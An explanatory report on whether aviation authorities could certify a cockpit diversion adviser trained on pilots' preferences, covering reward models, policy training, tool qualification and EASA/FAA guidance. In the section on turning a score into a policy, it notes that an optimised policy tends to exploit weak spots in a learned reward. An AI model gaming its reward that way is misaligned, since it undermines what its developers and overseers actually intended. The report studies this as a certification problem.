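# Can aviation's learning assurance rules certify components trained on human preferences?

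## What certification asks for and what a preference-trained component is

In aircraft certification, a government authority approves the design of an aircraft or its equipment before it enters service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Much of what they approve today is software, which they approve by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and each requirement to a test.

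Machine learning fits that method badly. A developer collects examples, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the examples, and no engineer writes the steps that turn an input into an output. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the problem to the usual techniques' assumption that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. Authorities are therefore developing a substitute called learning assurance, which consists of planned evidence that the data, training and testing were adequate for the component's intended function.

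Some learned components pose a further problem because even their objective is learned. People pick the better of two options, a first model is trained on their picks to score options, and a second round of training optimizes the component for that score. The technique is best known from chatbots. In a cockpit, it would suit decisions that experienced pilots can judge more easily than they can write rules for. Whether an aviation authority could approve such a component is an open question.

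### Failure conditions and levels of rigour

The company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to show that its design meets the rules, and the authority then decides whether it has shown this adequately. For systems on large aeroplanes, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a European counterpart with the same number. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European text as a single requirement that avionics should safely do what their designers intended in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. A method that the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule is called a means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one for section 25.1309, but an applicant may propose another.

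The analysis begins with effects on the aircraft rather than the inner workings of the equipment. A failure condition is an effect on the aeroplane, its occupants or other people that results at least partly from one or more failures or errors. The definition takes into account the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. The FAA counts a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, so a component can work exactly as built and still cause a failure condition.

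Early in a project, the applicant carries out a functional hazard assessment, grading the consequences of losing each function of the aircraft and its systems, or of that function going wrong. The grade determines how rare the failure condition must be and sets the development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour the developers must apply. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* also bases the DAL scale on the consequences of failure.

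| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
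| Minor | Slight loss of margin, or slight extra work such as a routine change of flight plan | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion came from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so the British assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The FAA still treats the numbers as aids to judgment. Meeting them is never enough alone, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe,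 however unlikely that failure is.

An engineer can estimate a pump's or relay's failure rate from service records. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the first day until someone removes them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept that software can still be given a probability of failure, because its inputs arrive more or less at random even if the code never changes, but they object that measuring that probability would take too long. If a system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running ten copies in parallel would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure.

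Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, distrust reliability statistics, which usually assume that every run has the same chance of success. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day.

Authorities therefore ask for a level of rigour rather than a failure rate. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, lists objectives for each level and warns against inferring a failure rate from a level. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who chooses this route should satisfy every objective for the level assigned by the safety assessment. Nobody can test a complex program exhaustively, so authorities look for systematic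 work to find and correct errors, and want more of it where the consequences of an error are worse.

### The diversion adviser

An imagined cockpit function, the diversion adviser, illustrates what this means for a preference-trained component. It ranks airports when a flight cannot continue to its destination, for example because a passenger has fallen ill or an engine has shut down. The figures given for it are assumptions.

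The applicant recruits 40 airline pilots as raters, the people whose judgments will serve as training or test data. Each pilot makes 500 comparisons, for a total of 20,000. In each comparison, the pilot sees a situation in flight and two options, and chooses the better one. Each option is an airport and an outline of how to get there, including the route, altitude and expected fuel on landing.

The product has two versions. Version 1 carries aboard a reward model, a model trained on comparisons to score options. It scores each airport within reach, together with a standard plan from the aircraft's existing flight computer, and ranks the airports. Version 2 carries a policy, a trained system that chooses actions or outputs. The policy proposes its own complete diversion plan, and the applicant has trained it on the ground to score well on the reward model. Neither version keeps learning in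 service. The FAA calls such systems "learned" to distinguish them from "learning" systems, which adapt as they operate.

The FAA remarks that a predictive windshear system may be very complex inside but has only a few possible failures: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the function. The adviser's possible failures are similar. If the screen goes blank, the crew fall back on charts and their dispatcher, which is more work but familiar. A plausible ranking with a poor airport at the top is a more severe failure, since a busy crew may accept it.

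The applicant may count the pilots' ability to notice a bad suggestion in its favour, but must also account for a long diversion time. On balance, this report assumes a significant reduction in safety margins, which makes the failure condition major and the level DAL C for both versions. An authority could reasonably object that the same bad ranking might be hazardous over an ocean, with one engine out and few airports within range. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to quantify how often crews make mistakes. A real applicant would have to argue for its classification with pilots and human-factors specialists, probably in a simulator.

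### From comparisons to a score

The technique for turning judgments into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its first half as a statistical estimation problem. Each option is supposed to have a hidden quality that nobody can observe directly. What one can observe is which of two options a person picks. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

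P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options in the same situation. Suppose the adviser's raters see a flight with a seriously ill passenger. Airport A is forty minutes away with a wet runway and a strong crosswind, and airport B is seventy minutes away, dry, with a large hospital nearby. If A scores 1 higher than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a pilot will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

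Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from recorded choices. The scores start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it maximises the average logarithm of the probability the formula gives each choice. With a gap of 1, a pilot who picks A contributes log 0.73, or −0.31, and a pilot who picks B contributes log 0.27, or −1.31. The choice of B pushes the parameters towards a smaller gap more strongly than the choice of A pushes them towards a larger one. If all 40 pilots judged this one pair and 29 of them chose A, these effects would balance at a gap of 0.97.

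The score has to depend on features of the situation and the option, because a model that only stored a score for each airport would be useless in a new situation. In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues work through, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. For the adviser, the features might be runway length, crosswind, flying time and distance to a hospital. A neural network builds its own features from the raw inputs, which usually improves the fit but makes the weights much harder to interpret.

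Some properties of the formula matter a good deal to an authority, though none of them is a defect in the software:

- Only differences count. Add 5 to every score and each prediction stays the same. Since raters compare options within one situation, one could even add a different amount for each situation. A score of 2 on Monday's flight and a score of 2 on Tuesday's have no common meaning, and there is no value above which an airport is safe.
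- The gaps add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A beats C by 2, and the model predicts 88% for that pair even if no pilot ever compared them. Whether real pilots are so consistent is something the applicant would have to check.
- Disagreement and indecision look alike. A gap near 1 fits 29 pilots who always choose A and 11 who always choose B. It fits equally well a group in which every pilot wavers and picks A about seven times in ten.

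The options can also be trajectory segments, meaning stretches of behaviour over time, such as a complete diversion plan rather than a single choice of airport. *RENEW* (2026) gives the same formula for pairs of segments, with an extra label for ties. It uses the comparisons to correct a model of how the environment behaves, though their usual purpose is to learn what people want.

### From a score to a policy

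Version 1 needs only the score, but Version 2 needs a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step recipe for language models. Developers first train a model that can do the task passably. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Finally, the first model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For the adviser, the first step could be training a model to imitate example plans by pilots and dispatchers. The policy then proposes plans for thousands of simulated emergencies, and no pilot looks at most of them, because the reward model scores them in place of the raters.

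A policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find its weak spots. The reward model has seen only the plans in the comparisons, and somewhere outside them there will be odd plans that score well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximises

average score − τ × (divergence from the starting policy)

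where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets the strength of the penalty. A common algorithm for the job, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how far the policy can move in any one update.

A smaller τ makes the trained policy favor higher-scoring plans more strongly. The ideal solution multiplies each plan's starting probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting policy proposes two plans equally often and their scores differ by 1. At τ = 1, the trained policy proposes the better-scoring plan 2.7 times as often as the other. At τ = 0.1, it proposes that plan about 22,000 times as often. Training with τ = 0.1 therefore turns a preference shared by 29 pilots in 40 into a near certainty, and it would do the same with a score gap of 1 caused by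 a quirk in the data.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Version 2 does not use these methods, so its applicant can at least show the authority a score from the reward model.

### What nobody has written down

Lambert notes that training on human preferences arose mainly for problems that are hard to specify. This is its appeal, but it also creates a difficulty for certification, because an applicant normally starts from a specification and works down.

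Other learned components have a milder form of the same problem. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway detector. No text can describe every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers use many images and hope that the data will complete the requirement. Someone can still check whether each image is correctly labeled as containing a runway. But when a pilot prefers the windy airport to the distant one, that is a judgment, and another competent pilot may disagree. Some parts of the decision can be checked, such as whether the runway is long enough or the fuel will last, and the reward model is meant for the rest.

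More testing will not fill the gap. The rate for a major failure condition is one per 100,000 hours, so by Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, ten copies running continuously should produce a first failure in about fourteen months, far sooner than at a rate of one in a billion. But they also point out that a tester has to decide whether each output was right. For a flight computer, the tester looks up the requirement. For the diversion adviser, the applicant can print the score of every airport in every test, but nobody has written down what those scores should be.

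## Establish which guidance applies and what it leaves out

At the end of 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a rule in force specifically for machine learning aboard aircraft. The general rules, above all section 25.1309, still apply to the diversion adviser, as do the accepted ways of meeting them, such as DO-178C. Everything that authorities and standards bodies have written for learned components is a proposal, a discussion paper, a draft standard or research. An applicant needs to distinguish between these because an authority can require some of this material in a particular project, even though none of it binds the whole industry.

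In Europe, the binding texts are the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on civil aviation safety, and the acts the European Commission adopts under it. EASA adds specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, and normally publishes a notice of proposed amendment (NPA) for comment before changing them. Its concept papers come before an NPA and carry less weight. In the United States, the FAA's regulations are binding, its advisory circulars describe methods it accepts, and its AI roadmap is a plan.

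### Two concept papers and four AI levels

The most detailed text for a European applicant is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 2), published on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Its 283 pages contain objectives for safety assessment, learning assurance, human factors and the organisation doing the work. EASA states in the foreword that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", and in a disclaimer that nothing in it guarantees approval.

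Objectives in the paper can still become binding on a project. EASA may cite the paper in a Certification Review Item, which records how one project will handle an issue the existing rules leave open. If EASA and the applicant agree in that document that the adviser will meet an objective from the paper, the applicant has to meet it.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the human user. The right-hand column shows each level applied to an imagined diversion function.

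| Level | Relationship with the user | A diversion function at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction and no link to a decision | Sorts airport weather reports in the background |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person who is taking in information, analysing it or deciding | Ranks airports for the crew |
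| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight | Starts the diversion while the crew supervise |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Diverts an aircraft with no pilot aboard |

Both versions of the diversion adviser belong at Level 1 because the crew choose the airport and fly there. The level does not depend on how the applicant trained the component, and it does not measure danger. A Level 1 function can have a hazardous failure condition if crews tend to follow it, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

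A system similar to the adviser already exists as a demonstration. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition held in September. One was FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Being a finalist does not mean that the system has been approved. Kairós stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker, which suggests that the system is Level 1.

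Issue 2 covers machine learning, including deep learning. EASA's description of the next issue suggests that this scope excludes reinforcement learning, and therefore Version 2, although Waller's slides include reinforcement learning under machine learning. EASA (2026) presents Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, as extending the guidance to additional techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit facts and rules). The proposal also explores Level 3.

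Comments on Proposed Issue 03 were due by 12 August, and EASA still lists the paper as a proposal. EASA (2023) published its proposed Issue 2 on 24 February of that year, and the final text followed a little over a year later. At the same pace, the final Issue 03 would appear in about June 2027. Until then, an applicant can use its objectives for reinforcement learning as a guide to EASA's thinking, but EASA may change them.

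### The route from the AI Act to an aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 lists requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, because Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. Applicants will have to comply with the requirements in whatever form the Commission and EASA give them.

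Whether the diversion adviser is a safety component depends on the 2024 definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*. The definition covers components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The applicant could argue that the adviser has no safety function, since a crew can divert without it. The second criterion is harder to dispute, because the applicant has itself classified a misleading ranking as a major failure condition, with a significant loss of safety margin, which comes close to conceding that a malfunction endangers people or property.

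The EU amended this arrangement through a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation extends the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The legislators describe this as a technical correction that leaves existing aviation authorities and procedures unchanged. It changes little for the adviser, because Article 108 had already added the duty to Article 17, which covers airworthiness.

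EASA is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, generic means of compliance and guidance, adaptations for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, covers the general part. EASA describes the NPA as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

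Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data that has no such answers. EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based techniques, hybrid systems and generative AI.

Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan found in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second NPA, planned for 2026, had not appeared either. This second proposal matters more to the adviser because it is meant to incorporate the framework into the rules for individual domains. EASA's list of regulations to amend includes Regulation 748/2012 on initial airworthiness, under which it approves aircraft designs. The general framework has no formal place in an aircraft approval until that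 regulation or its accompanying specifications are amended.

The wait will be longer for Version 2. EASA based the rulemaking task on Concept Paper Issue 2, so rules for reinforcement learning probably have to follow a final Issue 03 and then a further amendment, which would make them unlikely before 2028.

### The unfinished industry standard

Industry wrote DO-178C, but it gained force when authorities accepted it as a means of compliance, giving applicants good reason to follow it. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, have been working on a counterpart for machine learning since 2019, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Their joint committee has so far published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. The taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), expressly offers no guidance or objectives.

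The standard is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes the seventh version. The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers define the constituent's boundary and assure everything inside it as one unit. Existing standards continue to cover the rest of the system. In Version 1 of the adviser, the constituent would be the reward model plus the code that converts weather, aircraft state and flight plan into its inputs. The display would still be covered by existing standards as ordinary software.

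The committee kept the first issue narrow to limit the risk from a new technology. It covers only supervised learning that stops before the component enters service, and only up to DAL C. The hazard assessment comes first, and if it requires a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard.

The diversion adviser is exactly at that ceiling. If an authority graded a bad ranking as hazardous because of ocean flights, the adviser would need DAL B unless the surrounding system could justify a lower level for the learned part. At DAL B, Version 1 would fall outside the only industry standard written for components of its kind.

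The first issue also doesn't cover human factors or information security. The lack of human factors guidance matters here because the applicant wants credit for pilots noticing poor suggestions. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on human factors with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA's concept paper does cover human factors, so a European applicant would have to combine it with the first issue.

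The publication date has moved more than once. An older copy of EUROCAE's page listed 31 December 2025, and the August 2025 presentation listed June 2026. By that August, a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026, with the document still in draft and a meeting scheduled for 7 December. The name has also changed, from a "process standard" for products implementing AI to "development and assurance considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning.

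The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of ED-324. EUROCAE's page lists a preparatory report analysing the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The second issue is very unlikely to come out before that report. After either issue is published, an authority still has to accept it as a means of compliance.

### Case by case at the FAA

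The FAA released its 31-page AI roadmap in the summer of 2024. It contains principles and plans but no objectives for an applicant to satisfy. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) reported that the agency consulted industry and other regulators, including EASA, while preparing the roadmap.

Its split between learned and learning systems is the most useful part for the adviser, since both versions count as learned. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that a learning system may adapt in a way that worsens its performance and so weakens its original safety profile. The adviser avoids that risk. If the applicant retrains the model every year on fresh comparisons, each release is a new fixed design, and the applicant has to get the change approved.

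The distinction depends on when learning stops, regardless of the method. Version 2 is trained by reinforcement learning on the ground, so it counts as "learned", but that method puts it outside ED-324. However, fixed models go out of date. Hospitals close, airlines change their procedures, and pilots may come to see a long overwater diversion differently, but the scores stay as they were when training ended.

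With no general rule for machine learning, the FAA can settle requirements one project at a time. It has two main instruments for this:

- **Special conditions** add safety standards where the existing regulations are inadequate for an unusual design feature. The FAA has done this for electric engines. In January 2026 it extended a set of conditions dated December 2024 to cover another engine series, so a solution for one product can become a pattern for the next.
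- **Issue papers** record how the FAA and an applicant will resolve a technical or regulatory question in a project, such as which means of compliance to use. The FAA does not generally publish them, and a newcomer may never learn what earlier applicants agreed to.

The adviser would more likely need an issue paper than a special condition. Section 25.1309 already requires equipment to do what its designers intended, but there is no accepted way to show that the adviser does. The FAA could still impose a special condition if it concluded that the rule was not designed for a function with no written definition of a right answer.

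*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill, pending in August, that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill concerns new aircraft types such as electric air taxis. A faster process would not by itself supply a method for judging a reward model.

FAA-sponsored research may help with the method. Paul, Prince and colleagues tried an approach called Overarching Properties on an AI system for aligning an aircraft with a runway. The approach replaces a long list of objectives with an argument that a product has a few broad properties. One of them is that the defined behaviour matches the desired behaviour. The adviser is weakest on this property because its desired behaviour exists mainly in pilots' judgments. The report is research, so an applicant would need the FAA's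 agreement to rely on it.

News from autumn 2026 does not change this position. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reported on 21 November that the FAA was looking at AI as a tool for its own work on certification projects. Two days earlier, *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) reported revised standards for smaller aeroplanes on subjects such as stall behaviour, structures and electrical systems.

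### Where the diversion adviser falls

Set against these documents, the two versions of the adviser fare quite differently, even though a pilot might see much the same screen.

| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | Version 1: reward model aboard | Version 2: policy aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1309 | In force | Applies | Applies |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Final discussion paper, usable project by project | In scope, if comparisons count as supervised learning | Level in scope, training method not |
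| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, with responses to comments pending in September | In scope, on the same condition | Out of scope |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, consultation closed in August | In scope, on the same condition | In scope |
| EASA's second NPA | Planned for 2026, still to come in September | Would bring the framework into airworthiness rules | Needs a later extension to reinforcement learning |
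| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft, with a target of 31 December | In scope up to DAL C, on the same condition | Out of scope |
| FAA roadmap | Plan without requirements | Learned system | Learned system |
| FAA issue paper or special condition | Available now for a single project | Possible | Possible, with less to build on |

Although Version 2 is out of scope, an applicant can still ask for its approval under the general rules. The applicant must then propose its own means of compliance and persuade the authority to accept them.

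The table also treats each version as though it had only one learned part. Version 2 also has a reward model, which stays on the ground and is used to train the policy. Whether to treat the reward model as a tool or as part of the product is a separate decision from naming the policy in the application.

### Whether a pilot's choice is a label

Version 1's good position depends on its training counting as supervised learning, a condition that appears in four rows of the table. Supervised learning means learning a function from examples that each pair an input with the right output. For a runway detector, the input is an image and the output is the runway's position. The adviser's comparisons fit this pattern if the input is a situation with two options and the output is the option the pilot picked. In the simplest case, as Liu and colleagues showed, fitting the reward model is then ordinary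 logistic regression, a textbook example of supervised learning.

However, the function aboard the aircraft is slightly different. It takes a single option and returns a score, although no training example contains a score. The applicant can still test it by using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert scores into predicted choices and comparing these with real choices. Because only the differences between scores are meaningful, the applicant should define the function as ranking options and avoid presenting the scores as measurements.

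The word "right" is more of a problem. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their data. An auditor can confirm from the records that a pilot chose airport A, but not that A was the better airport.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as a matter of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That works only if people can agree on what an error is. On the pair of airports where 29 of 40 pilots chose A, a model that ranks A first disagrees with 27.5% of the pilots. That is the lowest error rate possible on that pair, but it would probably disqualify a runway detector.

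Suppose the authority still demanded 95% agreement with individual pilots. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the applicant could expect to reach that only for pairs of airports whose scores differed by about 3 or more, where nearly all pilots prefer the same airport. The applicant would be tempted to remove the contested pairs from the test, even though those are the cases in which a crew would most want advice.

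The examples in Concept Paper Issue 2 suggest that it was written with factual answers in mind. They include visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing, predicting climb rates and detecting damage in X-ray images. For most of them, the output can be checked against the real world, at least in principle. Assessing trainees' performance looks closer to a judgment, but that example takes up less than a page.

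EASA's definition of AI has become more favourable to the applicant. Issue 2 refers to technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", which fits a reward model poorly because training produces the objective. Waller's later slides use the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", which covers an objective inferred from 20,000 choices.

On balance, the texts cover the reward model because they describe a training method and do not limit what the labels may be about. But an authority could reasonably object that meeting objectives designed for factual labels proves less when the labels are opinions. The applicant would benefit from settling this in a Certification Review Item or issue paper before paying 40 pilots for 500 comparisons each. The document should state what a label records and what the authority will count as an error.

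### A boundary that depends on the algorithm

The policy's exclusion looks simpler, since EASA and the standards committee both name reinforcement learning as something to add later. A practical reason for leaving it out is that supervised learning starts with examples an auditor can inspect, while in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own plans. What it encounters in later rounds depends on what it learned in earlier ones, so there is no straightforward answer to who selected and labelled the data.

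In Version 2, the starting policy and the reward model both come from supervised learning, so an applicant could offer the usual evidence for those stages. The applicant would still lack evidence for the stage that produced the policy installed on the aircraft.

Direct preference optimisation could bring a very similar product within the draft standard. It fits a policy directly to the recorded comparisons, with a calculation much like logistic regression, and an applicant could plausibly call it offline supervised learning. In theory, given the same comparisons, starting policy and penalty, it aims at the same ideal policy as Version 2's method. Two companies could therefore submit policies that behave almost alike and find that the draft standard covers only the one trained with direct preference optimisation, which would have no separate reward model for the authority to examine.

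The applicant could also try to meet the definition of supervised learning by copying its finished policy. It could run the policy through 100,000 simulated emergencies, record the plans, and train a second network to reproduce them. The second network would have a fixed data set and a known answer for every example, so it would meet the literal description of supervised learning. But those answers would include every flaw the first policy had learned while being trained to maximize its score. If an authority asked where the labels came from, the applicant would have to say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning produced them.

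For these reasons, an applicant should not choose its training method based on the scope paragraph alone. If it wants Version 2, it should tell the authority early that the behaviour comes from optimising a learned score, and propose the draft objectives in Proposed Issue 03 as a starting point. Version 1 is an easier first project because it ranks standard plans from the existing flight computer, and an auditor can open the file containing its training data.

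## Decide whether the reward model is a tool or part of the aircraft

Version 1 of the diversion adviser carries its reward model on the aircraft. Version 2 keeps it on the ground, where the applicant can use it to train the policy, to score the policy's plans during testing, or both. The same network could do all of these jobs, but the applicant must provide different evidence for each. Airborne software has to meet the objectives for its DAL. A ground program that helps develop or check airborne software is a tool, and DO-178C has separate rules for tools.

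### When the reward model flies

In Version 1, the scores determine which airport appears at the top of the screen, so the reward model is airborne software at DAL C and the applicant cannot treat it as a tool. Under EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, learning assurance covers the data, the training and the trained model, while the ordinary software guidance covers the program that runs the finished network on the aircraft's computer.

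Existing standards may go further than this division suggests. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that a learned component of low criticality can meet all the objectives of those standards if its development workflow meets certain assumptions. But an authority may not accept this argument at DAL C, which is in the middle of the criticality scale.

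A higher level would rule out certification through EASA for now, because EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned constituents contain nothing at DAL A or B. It also allows no reduction of level for items inside a constituent. If an authority graded a bad ranking as hazardous, the applicant therefore could not keep the network at DAL C by adding simple checking code next to the reward model inside the same constituent.

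Even Version 1 involves a tool, the program that trained the reward model. EASA wants the applicant to document the credit it seeks from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. Credit means evidence that the authority accepts because the applicant used the tool.

### Three criteria and five levels

Tool qualification is evidence that people can trust a tool without checking everything it produces. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C's aim of confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. A tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output. For example, developers can use an unqualified compiler because they test the program it produces.

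Section 12.2 of DO-178C sorts tools by what an error in them could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the applicant also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the applicant claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

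The criterion and the DAL together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA's circular on airborne software and Rapita Systems give the same levels. The companion document DO-330, which the FAA accepts as a method, lists the objectives for each level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* refers applicants to the same section of DO-178C, so the classification should be the same under the FAA and EASA.

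### When it only trains the policy

In Version 2, the training program writes the policy's parameters, which go onto the aircraft, while the reward model's scores never do. Read literally, criterion 1 covers the training program, and the reward model is only an input to it, like a settings file. That reading would suit the applicant because the reward model would have no tool qualification level.

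It is hard to defend, though. Rapita Systems' example of a criterion 1 tool is a code generator that turns a description of the software's architecture into code. A fault in the generator's template would carry into the code. Similarly, if a reward model overrates long runways, training will produce a policy that favours them. The applicant should treat the training program and the reward model as one tool under criterion 1, which means TQL-3 at DAL C.

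An authority might classify them differently, since the criteria predate this kind of tool. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) compares the existing classification with machine-learning workflows and proposes extending the criteria for data management and training tools.

Assigning TQL-3 is easier than achieving it. The user of a tool first writes operational requirements for what the tool has to do. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the user must then check that these requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and run the tool in its working environment to confirm that it meets the need. For a code generator, the requirements can state which code should follow from each element of the design. For the reward model, the applicant might require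 that the model give the better score to the plan that a majority of qualified pilots would prefer. The applicant would then have to show that the model does this for plans no pilot has seen.

DO-330 also calls for requirements that identify the tool's failure modes and define how the tool responds to them, so that it does not produce wrong outputs. One obvious failure mode is a wrong score for a plan unlike any in the 20,000 comparisons. An ordinary reward model scores such a plan as it would any other, so the applicant would have to add a check that withholds the score.

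EASA's guidance on surrogate models fits the reward model better in some ways than the code generator comparison does. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slower, more detailed model, such as a physics simulation. EASA asks the applicant to establish how accurate the detailed model is, and to identify and mitigate the uncertainty that the approximation adds. The guidance does not mention human judgment, but the reward model approximates the judgment of 40 pilots in much the same way. Improving the reward model will not remove the pilots' disagreements.

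### Whether independent checks remove the need

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposed a risk-based filter for AI-based tools used by approved organisations. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" might not need qualification. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This proposal appears in a discussion paper, so an applicant could not cite it as a rule.

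More guidance on AI tools may follow. Waller's slides list trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. In Issue 2, EASA promises a table of qualification levels tailored to domains that lack software assurance guidance. Outside aviation, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) mentions ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety that includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

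Whether the exemption can cover a reward model depends on which output someone verifies. Suppose training uses 100,000 simulated emergencies and the policy proposes eight plans for each. The reward model then produces 800,000 scores, forty times the number of comparisons the pilots made. Nobody will check them all. A pilot also couldn't confirm that 1.7 was the right score for a plan, because only the differences between scores are meaningful.

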